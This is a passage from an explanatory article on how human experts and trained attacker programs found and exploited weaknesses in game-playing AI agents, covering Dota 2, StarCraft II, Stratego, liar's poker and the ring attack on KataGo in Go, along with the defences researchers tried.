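Agents trained by self-play can also forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article, published in October 2019, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent favours rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and a later one returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no lasting progress. The self-play methods used in two-player poker avoid this problem by averaging strategies from all of training, whereas the Dota 2 agents played with only their latest strategy.

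Self-play caused a milder problem in the 2017 bot. Two days after Pajkatt's win, OpenAI found that a new version was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. It had learned to bait its opponent by looking weak, because the copies of itself it trained against attacked too eagerly. More self-play removed the problem as the copies learned not to take the bait. Until then, the developers used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

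### OpenAI Five's public games

For the five-player game, OpenAI tried to vary the training from the start. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

Each older version of the agent had a score that determined how often the current agent played against it. The score went down when the current agent won and stayed the same when the current agent lost. With 100 equally likely old versions, one win made the beaten version about 1% less likely to be chosen again. The agent therefore kept playing against old versions that could still beat it.

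The developers also randomised the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. In matches, OpenAI Five always bought the same items for each hero, but in training the system swapped, added or removed some of them. This generalised the fix OpenAI had made after Pajkatt's win, because it prepared the agent for purchases nobody had yet used against it.

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in August 2018. Berner and colleagues report that in its earlier play, it tended to take large group fights and fell far behind if opponents avoided them early on. By the time it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, it had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OG had tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses.

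OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April to find out whether people could exploit it, as they could the 2017 bot. Its two wins over one team were too little evidence of how it would cope with more unusual tactics. The agent played 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the organisers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once.

In the competitive games, 3,193 teams played OpenAI Five 7,257 times. It won 7,215 games (99.4%) and lost 42 games to 29 different teams. But 3,140 of its wins came from games that the humans abandoned, some before play had begun. It won 99.0% of the remaining 4,117 games. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win won only 24% of the time.

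The losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and only three others won three in a row. These figures don't quite fit with 29 winning teams, because ten wins for one team, three for each of three others and one for each of the remaining 25 would make 44, more than the total number of losses. Still, one team accounted for almost a quarter of the losses, and an average team, with a 1% chance of winning each completed game, would practically never win ten by luck.

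Joyletto's *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* says the team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack in several places and avoiding fighting the whole enemy team at once. This is a plausible counter to an agent that relied heavily on group battles. Berner and colleagues mention that at one stage of training all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, one of the three main paths across the map. They assigned heroes to lanes at random to discourage this, although a later test suggested it made little difference.

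Split-pushing was evidently not easy to copy. It requires five players to coordinate and to know when to retreat, so the winning streak may owe as much to the team's skill as to a weakness in the agent. Most teams also had little time to study the agent, since they played an average of just over two games each in an event that lasted a little more than three days.

The humans' results are also weak evidence of how far OpenAI Five was from perfect play. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human response to a visual cue, and it received all the visible information at once instead of having to click around the map. These advantages could make up for strategic mistakes. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch for two months, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games without having been trained specifically to exploit it.

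### MaNa and the warp prism

StarCraft II is normally a contest between two players. Each gathers resources, builds an army and scouts to find out what the other is building. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units.

In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar won 5–0 against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO normally played Zerg, but MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

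DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that AlphaStar was a group of agents and that the developers picked a different one for each game against the two men. A habit seen in one game might therefore be missing from the next, as when Polaris switched strategies in limit hold'em. A commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) says that TLO didn't know while he was playing that the agent changed between games.

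On 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced these results, MaNa played another agent in a live game and won. He used a warp prism, a flying transport, to drop units at the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time AlphaStar brought its army home, MaNa lifted the units out, then came back when the army left. AlphaStar lost time it could have used to attack, while MaNa built up a stronger army.

Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that AlphaStar's problem was responding to the warp prism "perfectly consistently". A StarCraft game contains thousands of decisions, so MaNa could test the response several times in a few minutes, discover the pattern and use it in the same game.

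AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to AlphaStar's "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly. But the drops may not have decided the game by themselves. The article that opens the forum thread gives more credit to MaNa's careful scouting and his large force of Immortals, heavily armoured units that are effective against the Stalkers AlphaStar had built. One forum user reports that MaNa said in a video that the drop had not won him the game. Both explanations could be right, since the drops could have given him time to build that force.

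The agent he beat also differed from the earlier ones, which had received information about every visible unit on the map at once, as if playing with the view zoomed out. The new agent had to move a camera around, as humans do, and DeepMind had trained it for only seven days. It may have been less able to handle a small attack at home while directing its army elsewhere. MaNa also had five weeks to think about his first five games.

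DeepMind played down the camera's effect because the new agent had reached almost the same rating as a version without it. But that rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so a weakness against repeated drops would not have lowered it if none of them used a warp prism as MaNa did. One game cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

### Exploiter agents

AlphaStar's January agents had trained in a league, playing against its current and earlier members, and some had the task of beating one particular rival. Before the next test, Vinyals and colleagues gave the job of finding weaknesses to dedicated agents called exploiters.

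The new league trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside three main exploiters and six league exploiters. The main exploiters played only against the main agents, so they could adopt risky tactics that a sensible opponent would easily defeat. The league exploiters looked for tactics that worked against the whole league.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league. It then reset the exploiter to its starting point so it could search for a different weakness. The main agents trained against the frozen copy until they learned to deal with it.

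They also concentrated on the opponents that gave them most trouble. If a main agent beat an opponent with probability x, the system chose that opponent in proportion to

(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 95%, 80% and 30% of the time. It would play the third in 92% of these games. If it chose at random, it would meet that opponent only a third of the time and could neglect a rare tactic while still winning most of its games.

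In a smaller experiment with one race and one map, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The main agents in the full league also improved over time against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of training, including early attacks with flying units. Both results come from games against other agents, so they don't show whether a person could still find a weakness.

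Exploiters have as much difficulty as other agents in discovering long, unusual plans, so they can miss the weaknesses those plans would expose. Vinyals and colleagues eased this problem by starting all the agents from human games and rewarding the main ones for following openings that people had used. Without human games, an agent in the smaller experiment reached a rating of only 149, compared with 418 for the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. Learning from human games prepares AlphaStar better for tactics that were common in those games than for ones that somebody invents to use against it.

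*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiter agents with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

### Anonymous games on the public ladder

DeepMind tested the new AlphaStar in 2019 on StarCraft II's public ranking system in Europe. This version used an in-game camera, had stricter limits on how fast it could act, and played all three races on four maps. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each race and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

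AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to take part but did not know when they were playing it. Blizzard's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, says that anonymity would help keep conditions the same from game to game. Packt Hub quotes Blizzard as saying DeepMind wanted opponents to use "their usual mix of strategies". Anonymity was reasonable for comparing AlphaStar with ordinary players, but it prevented the kind of study the poker professionals had done. A player who didn't recognise AlphaStar had no reason to try a strange tactic on it or discuss it with its other opponents.

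Vinyals and colleagues stopped the anonymous test of a half-trained version after people identified it, and used several accounts to help keep the final version anonymous. The final version played only 30 games with each race. If one opponent in 100 used a tactic that always beat it, there would still be about a 40% chance that nobody would use that tactic in the 90 games.

The researchers acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Comments by two players hint that such weaknesses remained. TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser, said AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he did several things at once, and MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Neither comment shows that a player could have used them to win consistently, and DeepMind did not publish a long match in which a professional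 knowingly played the final version repeatedly.

### Hidden information or unfamiliar situations?

Both games hide much of the map, but many of these tactics would still have worked if the agent could have seen everything.

| Tactic | Did it depend on hidden information? | Why it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Early magic wand | No | The bot had not trained against it |
| Drawing creeps away | No | The bot did not know how to stop it |
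| Early speed items | No | The bot could not cope with a faster opponent |
| Split-pushing | Partly | Players out of sight could threaten several places |
| Warp prism drops | Partly | The transport could approach unseen, but AlphaStar also repeated its response after seeing it |

The clearest use of hidden information came from the 2017 bot itself. By the fourth day of The International, it had learned to cast razes from where its opponent could not see it. This stopped the opponent's magic wand from gaining charges, under a rule that OpenAI's developers did not know about until Sumail pointed it out. The bot may have learned this by playing copies of itself that bought an early wand, after the developers added Pajkatt's purchases to its training.

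The distinction affects what a developer should fix. An agent that loses because it cannot see an attack coming needs to scout more, or to divide its defences so that the opponent cannot count on finding a gap. Randomizing its choices, as a poker program does, can help. Randomizing does much less for an agent that sees dozens of creeps following its opponent but has not learned a good response. That agent needs to train on the situation, which its developers can arrange only after an exploiter or a human has found it. Go programs, which see the whole board, later turned out to have weaknesses of this second kind too.

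## Stratego and liar's poker, 2022 to 2025: experts facing agents that randomise

Like the agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, those for Stratego and liar's poker learned by self-play. But these last two games reward bluffing, so the developers changed the learning process to make it settle on a mixed strategy instead of cycling between strategies.

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, and the players take turns moving one piece. Each player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not which piece is which. When one piece attacks another by moving onto its square, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The Marshal has the highest rank, but the low-ranked Spy can capture it by attacking. Bombs and the Flag cannot move, and capturing the Flag wins the game.

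A Stratego player can arrange their pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. A human testing a Stratego agent can vary the starting layout, attack early or late, and bluff by chasing a strong piece with a weak one. Each attack is also a probe because it reveals one of the agent's pieces, though it also reveals the attacking piece.

### DeepNash on Gravon

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's agent DeepNash. In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and won 42 (84%). This put it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

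Two of DeepNash's Gravon games show why its bluffs were hard to read. In one, DeepNash used an unknown piece to chase the opponent's Colonel, the third-highest rank. The opponent apparently took the piece for the Marshal and led it to a Spy, which attacked and lost because the piece was a Scout. In the other, the opponent apparently thought an unknown piece was weak and attacked it with a Colonel, but the piece was the Marshal and the Colonel was lost.

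DeepNash also chose its layout at random and could produce billions of different ones. It was still partly predictable, because these layouts shared tendencies that a regular opponent could have learned. DeepNash nearly always put its Flag on the back row, usually behind Bombs. It often placed the Marshal and the General, its second-highest piece, on different sides of the board, with the Spy not far from the General or a Colonel.

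The Gravon players had little reason to study DeepNash. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the players did not know they were facing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. Many strong players had also left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. At the 2023 world championship, where players knew what they were facing, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine. Luck alone could explain the drop from 84% on Gravon to 68%, but DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

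The most serious search for weaknesses took place during development, when Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, worked with the DeepMind team from June 2021 and looked for faults in successive versions. The team added some hand-written rules in response to the games against humans. One rule excludes the Spy as a possible identity for any opposing piece that could have attacked DeepNash's already revealed Marshal but did not.

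A human who knew this rule could hold the Spy back once and attack with it later, or do the same with a Marshal by declining to take a known Colonel. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sometimes wrong, but they do not report that anyone tried to exploit it. They added it because it seemed to help against humans. The rule made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself without it, so self-play alone would not have revealed the need for it.

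### How the training settles on a mixture

Matching pennies shows how DeepNash learned. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling on this equilibrium, as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

DeepNash's training method, called R-NaD, charges each player for moving away from a reference strategy:

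adjusted payoff = payoff − η × ln(current probability / reference probability).

The opponent gains whatever a player loses through the penalty, so the game stays zero-sum. With this penalty, the strategies settle at a fixed point, which the method uses as the reference for the next round. The table shows how often each player chooses heads when η is 0.2 and both begin with a strong bias. Perolat and colleagues give the first round, and the other two follow from their formula.

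| Round | Player who wants a match | Player who wants a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

This process has been proven to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games when calculated exactly. DeepNash used a neural network and a limited number of training steps, so it could only approximate one.

The network also gave plainly bad moves a small probability. An opponent who knew this could shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for a blunder. The Gravon games ended in a draw after 200 moves without an attack (100 by each side). If DeepNash had made a losing blunder on 1% of its turns, the chance of at least one blunder over 100 turns would have been 63%.

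DeepNash's developers removed every move with a probability below 3%, including any sound bluff that it should have made 2% of the time. Perolat and colleagues warn that a strategy with too little randomness becomes exploitable.

### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

In 2025, Sokota and colleagues tested their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, which gave him good reason to look for weaknesses, and they spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare between games.

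Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. De Boer thought Ataraxos had a large handicap because Niemeijer could adapt and it could not. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he earned $1,300. He could afford to experiment, because giving up five games to testing would have cost him at most $500, while a trick that won the other 15 would have earned him $1,500.

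Sokota and colleagues describe this opportunity but do not say how Niemeijer used it, which habits he suspected, or whether he played any game mainly as a test. He won only once, so he evidently did not find a trick he could repeat.

The match provides less evidence about subtle weaknesses. Ataraxos drew a new layout at random for each game and surrounded its Flag with Bombs in about two thirds of the layouts. Even if Niemeijer had seen every layout in full, he could have estimated that proportion only to within about 21 percentage points from 20 games. He had far more chances to test how Ataraxos reacted to a threat, because a Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves. If Ataraxos had answered a threat the same way every time, as AlphaStar answered MaNa's warp prism, he would probably have noticed.

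Players did notice habits in Ataraxos's play. It put strong pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner more often than humans do, and it kept its Scouts for longer. It used some common bluffs sparingly but made others that humans consider too risky. As with Claudico's limps, these habits did not necessarily weaken its play. After the match, visitors to a demonstration at the 2025 world championship played Ataraxos 40 times and won two games, but they would have had little time to study it.

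Niemeijer had more practice against the agent in Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues trained a separate version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four series of 50 games against leading players, who again knew that it would not adapt. In the first three series, Ataraxos chose its moves directly from its neural network. In the fourth, it also searched ahead before each move.

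| Opponent | Searched ahead | Wins, losses, draws | Score, with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | No | 29–17–4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot | No | 36–12–2 | 74% |
| Niemeijer, first series | No | 26–21–3 | 55% |
| Niemeijer, second series | Yes | 31–14–5 | 67% |

Ataraxos's score rose by 12 points in the second series, although Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same way of choosing layouts. If he had found a serious flaw in that method, the score should have fallen. He may still have learned something, because the search probably helped Ataraxos. Luck alone would also produce a change this large about one time in five. And the researchers chose him because he had lost by the least, so his first result probably made the two sides look closer than they were.

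### How Ataraxos stays unpredictable

During training, Ataraxos received a bonus for varied layouts and a penalty for straying too far from random legal moves. The developers gradually reduced both. When they reduced them too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but then lost most of its randomness, which stopped it learning and often made it easy to exploit.

In the 20-game match, Ataraxos also searched ahead. Before each move, it guessed at many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and simulated the next 40 moves. It used the results to adjust the probabilities from its neural network, then picked a move at random according to the new probabilities. A penalty kept these close to the old ones. Without the penalty, Ataraxos's rating in tests fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search. The simulations assumed that the opponent would play like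 Ataraxos, so without the penalty the search favoured moves that exploited quirks in its own network's play.

The guesses about hidden pieces rest on the same assumption, and a human could try to mislead Ataraxos with a layout it would rarely choose itself. One test suggests the damage might be modest, as Ataraxos's rating fell by only 70 points when the developers replaced the trained guesses with ones suited to an opponent who plays at random. But layouts designed to deceive Ataraxos might do more harm than crude guesses did.

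### Hard to predict is not the same as safe

Randomising makes an agent's habits slower to detect. Suppose an unknown piece chases a player's Colonel, and losing the Colonel would be five times as bad as capturing a bluffing Scout would be good. Attacking the pursuer is worthwhile only if more than five in six chases are bluffs. A player would need to see about 53 chases to tell whether an agent bluffs ten percentage points more or less often than that. At two chases per game, that takes 27 games, more than Niemeijer's whole match. A player could spot an agent that bluffed every time after a handful of chases.

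But an agent can be impossible to predict and still lose. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock pays 2 instead of 1, a player who chooses at random with equal odds is still unpredictable, but loses an average of 1/3 per throw to an opponent who always throws rock. The equilibrium is to throw paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each. Training that preserves randomness helps an agent only if it also finds the right proportions.

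Nobody can check those proportions across the whole of Stratego. Perolat and colleagues say that computing a best response is infeasible in a game tree of about 10^535 nodes. Local best response, the attack that revealed large weaknesses in poker programs, tracks every hand the program might hold, which is also impractical in Stratego because there are 10^33 arrangements. The results against humans show that Ataraxos is extremely strong, but they put no upper limit on how much a perfect opponent could win.

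### Solly and the Wall Street players

A reduced form of liar's poker is small enough for researchers to train an opponent whose only task is to beat the agent. Each player receives a private row of digits, traditionally the eight-digit serial number of a dollar bill. A bid of "four 2s" claims that all the hands together contain at least four 2s. The next player must challenge or make a higher bid. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder can have the digits counted or make one higher bid, called a rebid. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong.

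In liar's poker, a human can test an agent with bids that misrepresent the hand, early or late challenges, and rebids. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly with a version of DeepNash's method. Its opponents came from a group of seven people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, including Victor Haghani and Eric Rosenfeld, co-founders of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. They played reduced games in which each player held either three digits from 1 to 3 or five digits from 1 to 5.

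The last row of the table gives Solly's result against the program the researchers trained specifically to beat it. Results are in units per 100 hands.

| Game | Opponent | Hands | Solly's result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits, two players | Humans | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Five digits, two players | Humans | 100 | +10 | 10 |
| Three digits, three players | Two humans | 100 | +17 | 15 |
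| Three digits, two players | Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |

None of the results against humans differs significantly from zero. They are consistent with Dewey and colleagues' claim that Solly plays at an elite human level, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an expert could learn to exploit it. In each two-player game, five people played only 20 hands each. A player dealt three random digits gets three of a kind, the strongest hand, about twice in 20 deals. Dewey and colleagues do not report that anyone deliberately probed Solly, or that the players had a rematch after studying it.

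In the three-player game, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding a mistake. They could have noticed the pattern quickly, but to exploit it they needed to know how often the rebids were bluffs. Even if they saw Solly's digits every time, they could estimate that share only to within about 17 percentage points from the roughly 33 rebids in the sample.

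Agents that do not randomise are much easier to read. In a preliminary three-player test, Solly faced two copies of OpenAI's language model o3, which bid according to the digits they held and responded as if others did too. One copy gained 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect the winning copy benefited from what the losing copy's bids revealed about its hand, and they expect humans would easily beat such models in the same way.

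The trained exploiter found a weakness in Solly that the human games could not have confirmed. It practised for a million steps against a frozen copy of Solly, far more than any person could play, and then won 12 units per 100 hands. In the three-player game, similar exploiters won about 25 units per 100 hands against two copies of Solly. These figures are lower bounds on Solly's exploitability.

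A person who knew the two-player exploiter's strategy would still need about 270 hands to confirm the profit. The humans finished 4 units ahead over their 100 hands of that game. The 95% range for their true result is a loss of 16 to a gain of 24, so they may have been exploiting Solly as successfully as the exploiter did, or they may have been losing to Solly.

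## Go, 2022 onwards: a weakness found by a program and used by a person

Go is a perfect-information game, so a program can look for the best move without having to bluff or randomise. If strange play still beats a strong Go program, the program must be misjudging positions it can see. Several of the tricks that beat the Dota 2 bot worked for the same reason.

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

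### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Users set the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

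The attacker began as a randomly initialised neural network and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but could not see its inner workings. Anyone who downloads KataGo can submit positions in the same way.

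An attacker playing at random would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version with no search. As the attacker improved, they moved it on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

The first attacker won by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few stray stones in areas KataGo had surrounded, so KataGo would score nothing there until it captured them. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

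They repeated the training against the repaired version, and the second attacker found a much more serious weakness. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing repair. The attacker always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
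| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, as local best response does for poker programs. A perfect player who took each colour half the time would win at least half its games against any opponent. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the trained attacker, which is at least 47 percentage points short. The largest possible shortfall is 50 points, so a stronger attacker could raise the bound only slightly.

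The attacking program is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a beginner's rank. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the research team's page *Human games*.

### The circular group

The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside, then fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo loses so many stones that its large lead disappears.

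KataGo has plenty of time to escape, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for a few months might find the saving move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network miscounts the liberties of a group that forms a ring. Information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it may travel back to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and treat the group as safe. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, describes editing positions one stone at a time. The big misjudgement appeared when an edit closed the ring, but not after other changes. He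 adds that his explanation is "definitely" not proven.

More search helps if the capture is close. The researchers took ten games KataGo had lost and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move every time, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the games. However, the attacker had also trained against deeper search and learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

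### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the attack paper, was ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to the Financial Times. He studied the attacker's games and used its method himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. He also captured the ring in the other game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

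The opponent in Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo made by someone with no connection to the researchers, although the article calls it KataGo. Pelrine also beat standard KataGo at 100,000 visits in a published game. He beat JBXKata005 even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a top human would expect to win with against anyone.

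Pelrine also adapted the method to Leela Zero, another superhuman program, which the attacker had not trained against. He won six of nine games with Leela Zero using 4,096 visits. The attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, though the comparison is not exact because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits in those games. Even against Leela Zero, the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine understood the general idea and could apply it to whatever Leela Zero did.

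Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. A player has to build the ring and surround it without prompting a defence, while holding enough of the board for the capture to decide the game. Much weaker players may also manage this. A contributor to the forum thread mentions a mid-level amateur who had reported a success two months earlier.

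### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others, each time training new attackers against the defended program.

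| Defence | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, to May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
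| Different type of network | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not need a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. After Wu added examples of this attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of its games, also at 4,096 visits.

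For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. This resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiter agents, though with one attacker instead of several. KataGo soon learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. The defence was partly successful. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games, but the ninth attacker still won 59%.

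All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. Someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo trained on many rings and still misjudged slightly different ones. Its weakness therefore cannot be only a shortage of examples. Libratus's weaknesses were easier to repair, because a response computed for one bet size also worked for sizes close to it.

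The third defence tested Wu's explanation. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design is probably not the whole cause. They suspect that gaps left by self-play contribute, but they did not test this by training a strong Go program another way. They mention a hybrid of the two network types that handled ring positions better but still misjudged some.

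Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, so the defences had not put the weakness beyond human reach.

Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. Searches that need less computing might therefore help a defender cover more variations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker first.

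### What made the search easier than in poker

The attacker could play as often as its developers' computers allowed, and played more than a million games in total, according to Mezha.Media. A person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play that many. KataGo stayed fixed during each stage of this practice, whereas the professionals who played Libratus had 20 days against an opponent that changed each night.

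The attacker could reuse a winning method because Go has no shuffled deck and the method did not depend on an exact sequence of moves. KataGo surrounded the bait in game after game, as predictably as AlphaStar had responded to MaNa's warp prism.

It was also easy to tell that the attack worked. A player with an even chance in each game would win 14 or more out of 15 only about once in 2,000 attempts, and nobody expected Pelrine's chances to be that good. In poker, confirming an edge as large as Libratus's takes about 35,000 hands by the usual sample-size formula. A Go expert can also review a single game and find the move that would have saved the group, whereas a single poker hand seldom reveals a weakness.

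### Would people have found it unaided?

The Financial Times was only partly right to call the flaw "previously unknown". Wu says in the forum thread that KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups was discovered in 2020 or 2021, and that he found the same error in other programs. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their attacker. They say that nobody knew a player could exploit the error consistently, and that, as far as they are aware, nobody had done so since KataGo's release in 2019.

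People had therefore found positions that KataGo misjudged, but not a reliable way to reach one from an empty board. Reaching one is hard because circular groups are rare in normal play and take many poor moves to create. In a game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. A human experimenting with such moves would see only a worsening position and would probably give up long before the capture.

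Wang and colleagues also tested simple, unusual strategies against KataGo. They wrote programs that played around the edge of the board, copied KataGo's moves in mirror image or moved at random. Some won games when KataGo did not search, but none did well once it searched with four visits.

The attacker first learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, then came to rely on rings. It could not regularly beat KataGo with search enabled until near the end of training. A patient person could have tried to learn the method in similar stages, because KataGo's old versions are public and Wu already knew about the ring. Since the attacker succeeded in 2022, nobody can now find out whether a person would have discovered the method without the program.
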